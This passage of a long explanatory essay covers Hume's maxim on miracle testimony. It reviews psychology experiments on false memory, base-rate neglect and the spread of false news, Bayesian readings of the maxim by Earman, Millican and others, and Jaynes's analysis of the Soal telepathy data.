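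Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine being arrested or winning a contest. Afterwards, they thought the event was more likely to happen to them than people who had only received information about it did. The researchers also visited householders in Arizona who could soon subscribe to cable television. About 47% of those who had imagined using it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits. This shows that imagining affects behaviour, but perhaps only by making the householders want cable television more.

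Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to picture having it. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle pains, imagining them made the disease seem more likely. When they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made it seem less likely. How easily something can be imagined therefore seems to matter more than the act of imagining it. Ease of imagining is a poor guide to whether a miracle happened, since a man sitting up on his bier is much easier to picture than the biology that prevents it.

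Imagining may affect beliefs about the past as well. Maryanne Garry and colleagues (1996) asked students how confident they were that various events had happened to them before the age of ten. Two weeks later, the students imagined some of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with one hand, and then rated all the events again. Among students who had first thought they had probably not broken a window this way, 24% of those who imagined it became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who did not. Garry and colleagues called the effect "imagination inflation".

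Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy objected in 2001 that regression to the mean could explain such changes. Suppose a student rates an event 1 on a scale from 1 to 8, partly because of a hasty reading or a passing mood. The next rating can only stay the same or rise, and will probably be nearer the student's average, whether or not the student imagines anything. They found that initially low ratings rose and initially high ratings fell, for imagined and unimagined events alike.

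Garry and others replied that regression should affect imagined and unimagined events equally, so it cannot explain why ratings rise more for the imagined ones. That is right if the events in the two groups start from similar ratings. Regression does explain much of the rise, since 12% of the students became more confident about the window without imagining it. The effect of imagining is at most the difference between the two groups.

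Experiments in which the researchers know what happened avoid much of this difficulty. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger (1998) had people perform some simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and only hear about or imagine others. In a later session the participants imagined some of the actions several times. The more often they imagined an action, the more often they wrongly said they had performed it in the first session.

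Imagining an event has small effects by itself, but researchers can combine it with false testimony. Alan Scoboria and colleagues (2017) reanalysed 423 reports from eight studies in which researchers had told participants that a made-up event had happened to them in childhood. They judged that 30% of participants had developed a false memory of the event and that another 23% had accepted to some degree that it happened. The rate of false memories rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal details and participants also had to imagine the event.

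Most of the events in such studies are ordinary, but Giuliana Mazzoni, Elizabeth Loftus and Irving Kirsch (2001) chose one that many people consider supernatural. After reading accounts of demonic possession, participants found possession more plausible and thought it more likely that they had witnessed a case as children. Only accounts set in the present day had this effect. These changes could have happened even if few participants became convinced that they had witnessed a possession. Still, the study is evidence that one person's report can make another person's more likely, which is one way for witnesses to lose the independence that Babbage's argument requires.

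### How children tell the improbable from the impossible

Adults can accept that something is possible even when they know they will never see it, such as an alligator under the bed. Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey (2007) asked 48 children between the ages of four and eight, and 16 adults, whether various extraordinary things could happen in real life. Children of every age agreed with adults that impossible things, such as eating lightning, could not happen. But children, especially the youngest, often said that things adults considered only improbable, such as drinking onion juice or finding an alligator under the bed, could not happen either. Three further experiments, which asked the question in different ways, gave the same result.

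Shtulman and Carey think that young children judge an event impossible when they try and fail to imagine circumstances in which it could occur. Jonathan Lane and colleagues (2016) tested the link between imagination and belief by asking people whether they could imagine strange things and whether those things could be real, and the two answers tended to agree. Hume's Indian prince was in a similar position to the children when he heard about frost.

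Shtulman and Jonathan Phillips (2018) found that young children also tend to say that people *could not* do things that are wrong or very unusual. A four-year-old may therefore mean something broader by "impossible" than an adult would.

Newer work suggests that even toddlers distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2024) showed two- and three-year-olds a machine that dispensed toys. Some children got a pink toy from a machine that held only purple ones, and others got one from a machine in which pink toys were rare. The experimenters then taught them an invented name for the toy. The children who had seen the impossible event learned the name better than the rest, while seeing the improbable event gave no such advantage. These toddlers could see what was in the machine, whereas Shtulman and Carey's children had to think of the circumstances for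 themselves. Young children therefore seem able to distinguish the two kinds of event but have difficulty working out what would make a strange event possible. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that something is impossible because one cannot imagine how it could happen, as adults also do.

### Do people weigh base rates when they hear a witness?

Hume advises hearers to consider how common an event is as well as how reliable the witness is. Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people do this by giving them a problem about a taxi involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the taxi was Blue. The court tests the witness in similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants were asked how likely it was that the taxi was Blue.

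Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue taxis, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. He would also call 17 of the 85 Green taxis Blue. So he would say "Blue" 29 times and be right 12 of those times, or 41%. Tversky and Kahneman put versions of the problem to several hundred people, and the most common answer was 80%. People who gave this answer treated the witness's reliability as the probability that his testimony was true.

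People did better when the base rate suggested a cause. In another version, the two companies have the same number of taxis, but Green taxis are involved in 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, yet the median answer fell to 60%, perhaps because people thought of Green drivers as reckless.

Some critics have questioned whether 41% is the right answer. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that a jury should care about the particular taxi in the accident, and that the mix of taxis in the city is not evidence about it. He had a point, since most of the taxis on that street at that hour might have been Blue. But anyone who answers 80% is in effect assuming that the two colours were equally likely beforehand. That is also a guess about the base rate, and a worse one if the only available figure is that 85% of the city's taxis are Green.

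Michael Birnbaum (1983) pointed out that a witness's error rate can depend on what he expects to see. A witness who knows that Blue taxis are rare may say "Blue" only when he has seen the colour clearly. Suppose that he was 80% accurate for both colours in the court's test, that his mistakes follow the standard model of how people detect faint signals, and that on the night he tried to make as few errors as possible. Then he is right about 71% of the time when he says "Blue". Similarly, a cautious person who knows how absurd a story sounds and tells it anyway deserves more trust than someone who reports wonders freely, though this cannot help much if the event is millions of times rarer than a Blue taxi.

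Other critics attributed the errors to the wording of the problems. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave students 15 problems of this kind, including the taxi problem. The students reasoned correctly about 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used counts, as in "12 of the 15 Blue taxis". Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled the results of 35 articles and found a smaller improvement, from about 4% to 24%, so about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong when given counts.

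### Do surprising stories spread further?

Hume thought that people love to pass on wonders. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 chains of tweets and retweets from 2006 to 2017, all about stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. About three million people took part. A false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds at about the same rate, so they did not explain the difference.

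Vosoughi and colleagues also compared the stories with what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days. The false ones were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. This fits Hume's suggestion, but it is a correlation. False stories differ from true ones in many ways, and nobody varied the novelty of a story while keeping the rest the same.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021. The original paper had reported that false stories spread more deeply and broadly through the network, as if by a different process. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false chains of the same size, these differences in shape almost disappeared. They argued that both kinds spread in the same way, but that each person who saw a false story was somewhat more likely to pass it on.

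The choice of stories also limits the result. Fact-checkers tend to examine claims that already attract attention or doubt, rather than dull reports that nobody questions. Vosoughi and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of stories that the fact-checkers had not covered, which partly answers this objection. Even so, their result is about disputed stories and does not show that falsehood in general spreads faster than truth.

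People who share a story need not believe it, as Hume noticed. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed Americans political headlines and asked some whether each was accurate and others whether they would share it. The first group rated false headlines that suited their own politics as accurate about 18% of the time, while the second group said they would share such headlines about 37% of the time. A story can therefore reach thousands of people through others who would doubt it if asked. Someone who hears it from several friends may mistake their interest in it for belief.

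### Facts about belief and standards for it

Psychologists need a standard independent of people's answers to count any answer as a mistake. Goff and Roediger knew who had broken a toothpick, and Tversky and Kahneman calculated their 41% with Bayes' rule. When Cohen rejected that standard, testing another thousand people could not have settled the argument, because the witness would still be right in 12 cases out of 29 even if everyone said 80%. A better experiment in favour of Spinoza would have shown only that Hume's wise man had to work harder to stop believing in a resurrection, not that anyone had a reason to believe in it.

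The findings can still affect what a careful person should conclude about miracle reports, because they bear on how often people give false reports. Someone who thinks an honest witness cannot be badly wrong about his own past should drop that belief after seeing the work on false memories. But a psychologist who persuades 30% of volunteers that they remember an ordinary childhood event has not measured how often a group of friends would wrongly report that a dead man had eaten with them.

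Knowing why people find a story attractive does not show whether it is true, either. The villagers around L'Aigle may well have enjoyed telling others that stones fell from the sky, but their story was true.

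## Hume's maxim in modern probability theory, 1987 to 2025

Experiments can show how often people misremember events or repeat stories they doubt, but a hearer still has to combine that knowledge with the improbability of the event, and Hume meant his maxim to show how. In 1987 two papers in the same issue of *The Philosophical Quarterly*, one by David Owen and one by Jordan Howard Sobel, restated his argument using Bayes' rule. Other philosophers followed, but they could not agree on a formula for the maxim. Some readings make it almost trivially true, while others make it informative but false.

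### One sentence, several formulas

Hume wrote that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Most interpreters take "establish" to mean "make more probable than not", and "more miraculous" to mean "less probable". But Hume does not say whether he means the probability of the event before or after the hearer learns of the report. "Its falsehood" could also mean either the probability that the report is false, given that the hearer has received it, or the probability of receiving such a report if the event did not happen.

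The chance that a positive test result is wrong can be very different from the chance that a healthy person tests positive. In Millican's medical example, the disease affects one person in a million and the test is wrong once in a thousand times, so the first chance is about 99.9% and the second is 0.1%.

Write M for the claim that the miracle happened and R for the claim that a witness reports it. Earman points out that Hume describes someone who has already heard the report, so he thinks both probabilities should take it into account:

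**P(M if R) > P(not M if R)**

Given the testimony, the probability that the miracle happened and the probability that it didn't add up to 1, so the first is greater than the second only if it is more than a half. On this reading, the maxim amounts to the claim that testimony makes a miracle more probable than not only if it makes it more probable than not. In 1993 Earman thought this triviality was a virtue in what Hume had called a "general maxim". By 2000 he was criticizing Hume for it, and quoted Campbell's joke that nobody had ever "ushered into the world with such solemnity" so insignificant a truth.

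Gillies (1991), in *A Bayesian proof of a humean principle*, and Sobel in the same year compared the prior probability of the event with the probability that someone makes the report and it is false:

**P(M) > P(R and not M)**

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the report makes the miracle more probable than not, then a true report was more probable beforehand than a false one, and the miracle must have been at least as probable as a true report of it. Millican (1993), in *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles*, showed that the condition is not sufficient with the example of a fraudster called Psychic Sam. Sam advertises predictions of local lottery winners in many newspapers, hoping that people will notice only a rare success. You buy the last ticket sold in a lottery, number 3247 of a possible 9,999, and Sam names your number. Beforehand, your chance of winning was 1 in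 3,247, and the chance that Sam would name your number and be wrong was about 1 in 9,999. The condition holds, but Sam's guess is worthless as evidence, so your chance of winning is still 1 in 3,247.

Another problem with Sobel's formula is that it turns into Earman's once the hearer knows that the witness has made the report, because the probability of R is then 1. Sobel therefore suggested that the hearer use the probabilities from just before learning of the report. Millican finds no support for this in Hume, who never discusses how likely it was that anyone would testify. Hume also writes as if a report that passes his test should be believed, which fits Earman's formula but not Sobel's.

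Babbage had noticed in 1838 that the maxim was ambiguous. One of his suggestions was to compare the prior probability of the event with the chance of getting the report if the event did not happen:

**P(M) > P(R if not M)**

Babbage's test is not sufficient either. Suppose an event has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and a witness reports it once in 2,000 times whether or not it happens. The report passes the test but is no evidence for the event. The test is also not strictly necessary, because a report makes the event more probable than not exactly when P(M) exceeds P(R if not M) × P(not M) ÷ P(R if M). But for a very rare event P(not M) is almost 1, and P(R if M) cannot be more than 1, so a report that fails the test by more than a tiny margin cannot make the event probable.

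Price's reading was much stricter, if Earman interprets him correctly. Price compared the probability of the event before the report with the probability, after the report, that the report is false. If a source's reports are true ten times out of eleven, whatever they are about, and it reports an event that had a one in a million chance, the event fails Price's test even though the report has a ten in eleven chance of being true.

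| Reading | Condition for believing the report | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earman | P(M if R) > P(not M if R) | Yes | Yes |
| Gillies and Sobel | P(M) > P(R and not M) | Yes | No |
| Babbage | P(M) > P(R if not M) | Almost | No |
| Price | P(M) > P(not M if R) | No | Yes, for improbable events |

Howson (2015), in *David Hume's no-miracles argument begets a valid No-Miracles Argument*, argues that Bayesians cannot conclude from Hume's criterion that a miracle is probable after the report. Sam's prediction shows why, at least for the Gillies and Sobel version.

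### The many ways of being wrong

In 1993 Millican proposed the same formula as Earman, though with reservations. He thought it could be useful even though it was nearly trivial, because most people he asked about a medical test ignored how rare the disease was. He later decided that this formula could not be what Hume meant. Hume wrote that the testimony must be "of such a kind" that its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event, which suggests that each kind of testimony has its own typical chance of being false. Millican calls this the Independence Assumption. Under it, a sober witness with nothing to gain would be equally reliable whatever they reported.

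Millican's reading fits the argument that leads up to the maxim, where Hume weighs "proof against proof", the strength of the testimony against the evidence from experience. In Earman's formula each probability already takes all the evidence into account, so there is nothing left to weigh. Earman therefore complains that the second half of the maxim, where Hume tells us to deduct the weaker argument from the stronger, counts the same evidence twice. That is a reason to doubt Earman's reading, since on Millican's the hearer has not yet combined the evidence and a deduction at least makes sense.

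If P(M) is the probability of the event and f is the typical chance of a false report, the chance that the event happens and the witness truthfully reports it is P(M) × (1 − f), and the chance that it does not happen and the witness falsely reports it is (1 − P(M)) × f. The true report is more probable exactly when P(M) is greater than f. On this reading, the maxim is correct and not trivial for the medical test. A positive result would make the disease more likely than its absence only if the disease affected more than one person in a thousand.

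The calculation assumes that there is only one way to be wrong. Millican shows what happens otherwise with an imaginary daily draw that has four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D. A is by far the most common, B is a hundred times rarer than A, C is a hundred times rarer than B, and D is a hundred times rarer than C. A newspaper prints the right result 97% of the time, and its mistakes fall equally on the three wrong results. Over 101,010,100 draws, A should come up 100 million times, B a million times, C 10,000 times and D 100 times. The paper's reports would then look like this:

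| Result in the paper | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97,000,000 | 10,101 | 99.99% |
| B | 970,000 | 1,000,101 | 49.24% |
| C | 9,700 | 1,010,001 | 0.95% |
| D | 97 | 1,010,100 | under 0.01% |

The same newspaper, with 97% accuracy, is almost certainly right when it prints A and almost certainly wrong when it prints D. Hume was therefore right that testimony is less credible when the event is less probable. But his maxim sets a limit on the error rate that is about three times too strict. B comes up in 0.99% of draws, so by the maxim a reader could believe a report of B only if the paper's error rate were below 0.99%. With an error rate of 3%, however, a report of B is almost 50% likely to be true. The corresponding error rate is about 0.03% for C, which comes up in 0.0099% of draws, and about 0.0003% for D, which comes up in 0.000099%.

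The factor is three because the paper can be wrong in three ways. If the true result is A, the paper has a 3% chance of making a mistake but only a 1% chance of printing B. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, where a mistake can take 999 forms, the maxim is off by a factor of 999.

A news report can be wrong in many ways. In 1967 Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, won the Grand National, a British horse race, after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Millican supposes that BBC announcers got something wrong in one report out of twenty. An error of some kind would then be much more probable than this result, and by the maxim nobody listening to the radio should have believed the report. But if one of the favourites had won, an announcer who made a mistake would be very unlikely to have named that horse and jockey and described that accident.

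We also cannot repair the maxim just by dividing the error rate by the number of possible mistakes, because some mistakes are more likely than others. Earman suggests that someone who misprints a lottery number will most likely swap two digits or get one of them wrong. In Millican's example of a foggy Scottish loch, a person might easily mistake a floating log for a monster, but need not be as likely to mistake a monster for a log.

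Millican therefore revises the maxim to say that no testimony can make an initially improbable event more probable than not unless a false report of *that* event, given that it did not happen, would be even less probable than the event itself. This gives the right result for the draw. When the result is not B, the paper prints B 1% of the time, which is slightly more than B's 0.99% chance of coming up, so a report of B is not quite credible. In the lottery, the chance of a false report that your number won is only about 0.001%, while the number's chance of winning is 0.1%, so you may believe you have won.

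In symbols, the revised maxim is Babbage's formula. Millican makes it a theorem by adding the condition that the event must be less probable than its going unreported if it happened. For a miracle with a prior of one in a billion, the condition holds if the chance that the witness would have missed it or kept quiet is more than one in a billion, which is a safe assumption about nearly any witness.

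Passing the test does not make a report credible, since the witness must also be likely enough to report the event if it happened. The revised maxim also gives no general reason to dismiss miracle reports. To apply it to the man who says he saw someone rise from the dead, we need to know how often people say such things when nobody has risen. That is a question for psychology and history, which Hume discussed in Part II, after stating the maxim in Part I.

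### Did Hume fail?

Earman uses almost the same condition when he puts Hume's argument in its best form. He and Millican therefore mostly agree about the mathematics, but they disagree about how much credit Hume deserves.

Earman calls the essay on miracles an "abject failure". His strongest argument is a dilemma. If Hume means only that we should be careful with miracle reports, especially from religious enthusiasts, everyone in the eighteenth-century debate already agreed. The deist Peter Annet had written that an extraordinary story needs more than common proof, and defenders of the resurrection accepted this and thought they had such proof. If Hume means that no testimony could be enough to establish a miracle, he is wrong. Earman challenges Hume's admirers to find a claim in the essay that is both interesting and plausible.

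He also finds an ambiguity in the Roman saying about not believing a story even if Cato told it. For any witness who sometimes lies or makes mistakes, there may well be a story so improbable that we should not believe it from that witness. It does not follow that there is a story we should not believe from *any* possible witness. For any given fallible witness, Laplace's urn could hold so many black balls that we should not believe the witness's report that the single white ball was drawn, but a sufficiently reliable witness could still convince us.

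The urn analogy may not hold for miracles. If the witness to a supposed walk on water saw either a man walking or an empty lake, the case resembles the urn. But the witness might have seen a man hanging by invisible wires from a balloon, or any number of other things, and each could lead to a different mistake. The case would then be more like the lottery. Earman concludes that whether a miracle's improbability weakens a report of it depends on the details of the case.

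Earman compares Hume with readers who want a quick way to dismiss nonsense. Charles Berlitz's *The Bermuda Triangle* sold several million copies. Larry Kusche then checked the disappearances one at a time and found that some had plain explanations. Another crew, for example, had seen one of the missing ships sink in a storm. Other cases had several possible ordinary explanations, and it was unclear which was right. Kusche's book was never a bestseller. Earman thinks that miracle reports need the same tedious work and that Hume, who did not examine the evidence for the resurrection, was trying to avoid it.

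The best reply is that the point about base rates is not a platitude. Millican credits Hume with anticipating, by more than two centuries, the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman called the base-rate fallacy. If everyone already understood the point, most people who heard about the taxi accident would not have answered 80%. Earman could answer that theologians in the 1740s took the improbability of miracles seriously. But it is easier to agree that a strange event needs strong evidence than to see that 99.9% accuracy may not be strong enough.

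Fogelin (2003), in *A Defense of Hume on Miracles*, argues that Hume's critics have misread him from the beginning. On his account, Hume uses Part I to set the standard that testimony for a miracle must meet and Part II to show that no actual testimony has come close to meeting it. This reading answers one side of Earman's dilemma, because it does not require Hume to prove that testimony could never be enough, and it explains why the essay has a second part. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the book the best defence of Hume on miracles.

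The reviewer's one reservation is that when excellent testimony conflicts with uniform experience, Hume can at most let us suspend judgement. We might then find a flaw in the testimony, change our view of the law, or discover some unnoticed feature that makes the event fit the law. The reviewer thinks we could never conclude that a miracle had happened, because an event either violates a law or does not, so one miracle cannot be greater than another. This objection takes Hume's wording too literally. Hume thought that raising a feather could be as real a miracle as raising a house, but he also told Hugh Blair that a weaker proof gives way to a stronger one. Two events can both break laws while the evidence for one law is better than the evidence for the other.

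Earman still has a fair complaint on Fogelin's reading. If Hume's argument depends entirely on how bad the actual testimony is, he needed to examine that testimony much more closely than he did.

Hájek (2008), in *Are Miracles Chimerical?*, defends Hume against the objection that his maxim would stop us believing lottery results. According to a summary of the paper, *Miracles are chimerical* (2020), he replies that the critics compare the wrong numbers. Alice's chance of winning is tiny before a newspaper reports that she won. But if the newspaper is wrong about such things only once in a thousand times, the probability that she won, given the report, is 999 in 1,000, far greater than the probability that the report is false. The maxim then gives the right answer. However, if both probabilities take account of the report, the comparison is Earman's, and a hearer must already know how credible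 the report is before using the maxim.

Hájek's more original idea is that Hume had a different sort of probability in mind, in which an event is also improbable if it resembles nothing in our past experience. A win for Alice is improbable but familiar, because we have seen other people win, whereas a dead man's return to life is unlike anything we have seen. Hájek therefore thinks Bayesian versions of the argument are anachronistic. Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, similarly defends Hume against Earman by arguing that Hume's probabilities are not the mathematical kind.

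This may well be closer to what Hume thought, but Hájek also sees that it would require us to reject reports of some findings of astronomy and quantum physics, which resemble nothing in ordinary experience either. Earman adds that we can find an analogy for almost anything. The Indian prince who doubted that water could turn hard had presumably seen molten metal do so as it cooled, and someone who wanted to believe in a resurrection could compare it with recovery from a catatonic state. If we measure probability by resemblance, we need a way of deciding which resemblances matter.

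### Can past frequency fix the prior?

Millican's revised maxim requires the hearer to know the event's prior, its probability before the report. For the disease in Millican's example or a lottery number, we can count cases or tickets. Hume thought we could find the prior of a miracle in much the same way, by comparing how often people tell falsehoods with how often laws of nature fail. Earman objects that nobody has observed such a failure, so counting would give a prior of zero, which no evidence could raise.

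Reppert (1998), in *Hume on Miracles, Frequencies, and Prior Probabilities*, objects instead that a frequency belongs to a class of events, and any particular event belongs to many classes. The resurrection of Jesus, if it happened, is a miracle, an event that the Bible reports, an event that Peter reported, and the basis of a religion. Each class may have its own rate of true reports, and Christians and their opponents disagree about whether the class of miracles in the life of Jesus has any members.

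Reppert shows that the difficulty also arises in baseball. A manager has to choose between two batters, Wallace and Avery. Overall, Wallace gets a hit in 27.2% of his attempts and Avery in 26.2%. But the pitcher is left-handed, and against left-handers Wallace succeeds 24.2% of the time and Avery 30.2%. Against this particular pitcher, Wallace has 4 hits in 11 attempts and Avery has 2 in 10. The philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended using the largest class that we cannot divide further in any way that makes a difference to the probability. But the manager still has to judge whether 21 attempts are enough to show a difference, and Reppert thinks nobody can settle that from the figures alone.

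Reppert is right that frequencies do not fix a prior without some judgement about which ones are relevant, but he has not shown that they place no limits on it. The manager may hesitate between Wallace and Avery, but he would be foolish to send in a man who had failed to hit the ball in ten thousand attempts. Resurrection has a similar record in every reference class whose members we can count without first settling the disputed cases.

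The chance of a false report raises the same problem. Religious enthusiasts in general may often be wrong about miracles. But Earman imagines witnesses who think faith should not depend on miracles and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record. Such witnesses might seldom be wrong. In his 1993 paper, Earman says there is too little undisputed data on actual religious miracles to estimate any of these rates reliably.

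Earman concludes that Bayes' rule does not prove even Hume's modest claim that no religious miracle has ever had good enough testimony, though he believes the claim himself. Someone who starts with a higher prior, or who trusts the witnesses more, can follow the same rule and reach the opposite conclusion. Reppert similarly concludes that a general theory of probability cannot show that everyone who believes in the resurrection is irrational, or that unbelievers are.

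### May a theist start with a higher prior?

Some defenders of the resurrection argue that the disciples cannot have stolen the body, because many of them later died for saying that Jesus had risen, and people do not usually die for what they know is a lie. On Reppert's account, Hume would answer that we have more experience of the dead staying dead than of people refusing to die for a lie, so the theft, however odd, is more probable than the resurrection. Reppert objects that Hume leaves out what God might want. Someone who thinks God may exist could find it quite likely that God would raise a great prophet from the dead, and much less likely that God would help a group of liars die bravely.

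A believer may therefore start higher, but belief in God alone makes little difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman is 50% confident that God exists, and thinks there is a one in a million chance that God, if real, would raise this particular man. Leaving aside other causes, her prior for the resurrection is one in two million. Becoming certain that God exists would only double it. If she stayed 50% confident but expected God, if real, to raise exactly one religious teacher from a thousand equally likely candidates, her prior would rise much more, to one in two thousand. Her expectation about what God would do matters most, and she needs some reason for it. If she got it from the Gospels, she cannot use it to raise the prior and then count the Gospels again as testimony at full strength.

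Dorothy Coleman objected in 1988 that this kind of reasoning justifies too much. One could as easily attribute an unexplained event to gremlins, fairies or aliens, given suitable assumptions about how they behave. Reppert replies that a hypothesis about gremlins is empty if people bring it in only afterwards, when other explanations run out. But if someone says beforehand what gremlins are likely to do, we can check whether it happens. He thinks Christians have expectations of this sort. They would expect God to heal people or raise them from the dead, but not to win championships for the Notre Dame football team. The discovery of Jesus's body would be devastating evidence against their belief.

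This is a good answer to the charge that a supernatural claim can never be tested. It does not show that the claim deserves a high prior, and Reppert does not say that it does. He thinks the evidence against gremlins is strong enough to outweigh even a high prior for them. An atheist could say the same about miracles, and the argument would then be about the evidence.

Earman considers the step from a miracle to a religion separately. Write G for the existence of a particular God. If the miracle is more probable when G is true than when it is false, then Bayes' rule gives:

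**P(G if M) > P(G)**

So a miracle can be evidence for a religion without proving it. It can also raise the probability of several rival religions at once, much as a scientific observation often fits several competing theories. The philosopher Richard Swinburne uses this method to argue that the Christian God probably exists. Earman accepts the method but, given his own credences, does not reach Swinburne's conclusion.

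### Does evidence for the law count against the exception?

J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who defended atheism, thought that believers in miracles must show both that an event happened and that it broke a law of nature. But the better the evidence for the law, the less likely it is that the event happened. Millican answers that the evidence for the law is separate from the evidence for the event. We learn that the dead stay dead from ordinary deaths, and would learn about an exception from witnesses and physical traces.

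He contrasts this with an improbable event that breaks no law. If someone says they have won the lottery, the fact that most people lose is a reason to doubt them. But in his view the law that the dead stay dead has "no negative impact whatever" on the Christian's position, since she accepts that law too.

That seems too strong. We learn little from ordinary deaths about what God can do, but we learn how often God intervenes. If God raised one person in a thousand, we would have noticed. A Christian who accepts this must think God almost never raises anyone, and so needs a special reason to expect an intervention in this case. Evidence for the law does not rule out the exception, but it limits the exception's prior probability for anyone who lacks such a reason.

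Michael Root defended Hume in 1989 with a more ambitious argument. He said we trust witnesses only because we assume that nature is uniform, so anyone who accepts testimony that nature is not uniform gives up their reason for trusting it. Reppert replies that we only need nature to be mostly regular. According to quantum physics, not every event has a strictly determining cause, yet physicists still rely on one another's reports.

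### The missing evidence for any intervention

Atheists and theists may therefore both have reasons not to treat a miracle as just a very improbable event. An atheist may think a violation of a law of nature is physically impossible, and so deserves even more doubt than the revised maxim would justify. A theist may think divine interventions are much less improbable than Hume supposed. Millican doubts that evidence about the usual course of nature can settle this disagreement, because people interpret that evidence partly according to whether they already believe in the supernatural.

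He concludes that we can still reasonably reject miracle reports because there is no good evidence for supernatural intervention of any kind, as the poor record of such reports shows, rather than because of the evidence for the particular law each miracle would break. If we all agreed that supernatural agents intervened now and then, apparently at random, we could treat a new report like a report of any other rare event and use the revised maxim. Someone who has found no trace of such agents cannot treat it that way.

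Millican's imagined message in the stars shows what evidence for a miracle could have been like. It would be convincing even though all earlier experience of the stars was against it, so a uniform record of nature cannot by itself make other miracle reports incredible. The absence of such evidence is also more noticeable because we can describe it so easily.

A successful argument for God's existence would weaken this case, though perhaps not by much. Millican accepts that if the order of nature showed that a benevolent creator existed, miracles would become somewhat more probable. But if there were still no evidence of any particular intervention, we should conclude that the creator could intervene but does not.

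The weight of the missing evidence depends on what a believer expected to find. Someone who thinks that God often heals the sick in answer to prayer should expect some cases to survive careful investigation, and should lose confidence if none do. Someone who thinks that God intervened only a few times, in one region two thousand years ago, would not expect modern investigators to find anything. Failed investigations weaken this second belief less, but the thousands of later reports don't support it either, and the believer needs a reason to think that God intervened only where nobody can now check.

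## Why strong evidence can fail to move a strong prior

A doubter can ask for more evidence when the only evidence for a miracle is an old story, but people also doubt claims that have a great deal of evidence behind them. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer at London University, tested people for telepathy and recorded tens of thousands of their guesses. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes calculated that luck could not explain the results, but he still did not believe in telepathy. He gave his reasons in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, a textbook published in 2003, after his death.

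### Mrs Stewart's guesses

In Soal's tests, one person knew which of five picture cards was the target, and another, who could not see it, tried to name it. Jaynes (2003), in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, discusses one subject, Gloria Stewart, who was right 9,410 times in 37,100 guesses. Random guessing would be right one time in five, or about 7,420 times. The standard deviation, which measures how far random results typically stray from the average, is 77, so her score was 25.8 standard deviations above what chance would give.

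These figures hold up. *On Grouping of Hits* (2017), a paper on card-guessing experiments, gives the same number of trials, taken from the 1954 book by Soal and his colleague Frederick Bateman. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* gives a smaller total of over 33,000 guesses in the usual set-up, 25% of them correct. Even that would put her about 23 standard deviations above chance.

Luck can also enter if experimenters choose what counts as a success after seeing the results. In a review of research on extrasensory perception (ESP), the statistician Diaconis (1978) calls this a common problem and uses a card-guessing experiment by Soal and Bateman as an example. Soal had found Mrs Stewart and another star subject, Basil Shackleton, by going back over old failures and comparing each guess with the card before or after the intended one. Anyone who tries enough scoring rules will find one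 that beats chance. The remedy is to fix the rule and then run a new experiment. Soal did run new ones, so choosing the rule afterwards cannot explain Mrs Stewart's score.

Jaynes calculated that her score was about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if telepathy gave her a 25.36% chance of being right each time than if she was guessing at random. He treated each guess as independent, although *On Grouping of Hits* reports that her successes came in clusters. He admitted this simplification and thought that correcting it would change the numbers but not his conclusion.

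*Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the chapter containing Jaynes's analysis, opens by rejecting a credence of zero in telepathy as too dogmatic. To find his own credence, Jaynes used a method from the British statistician I. J. Good, which is to imagine some evidence and ask how much of it would leave you undecided. Suppose a man keeps naming the digit you have secretly written down, and you know that he is either telepathic or lucky. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of telepathy by ten. If you would be undecided after ten correct answers in a row, your prior odds were 1 to 10 billion, the same odds Jaynes gave.

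A likelihood ratio of 10¹³⁶ should easily overcome those odds, but only if there are no possible explanations besides telepathy and luck. On that assumption, the probability of telepathy begins with more than a hundred nines, and Jaynes imagined how angry an ESP researcher who trusted this calculation would be with people who still refused to believe.

### Why more guesses do not help

Jaynes listed other ways such a report could come about. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, Mrs Stewart might have used a little mirror to trick the experimenters, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. He called all of these "deception", even the innocent ones. They are error hypotheses, meaning ordinary explanations of the evidence that do not require the claim to be true.

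Write T for telepathy, E for an undetected error, C for chance and D for the data. Bayes' rule gives:

**P(T if D) = P(T) × P(D if T) ÷ [P(T) × P(D if T) + P(E) × P(D if E) + P(C) × P(D if C)]**

Mrs Stewart's score is so improbable by chance that the last term hardly matters. If an error would produce the data as easily as telepathy would, then P(D if T) and P(D if E) are the same number, and it cancels:

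**P(T if D) ≈ P(T) ÷ [P(T) + P(E)]**

The data have dropped out of the formula, and only the priors are left. Suppose someone has a prior of one in a billion for telepathy and one in a thousand for an undetected error. As guesses accumulate, their credences change like this:

| How many times better telepathy or error predicts the data than chance does | Chance | Undetected error | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
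| No data yet | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
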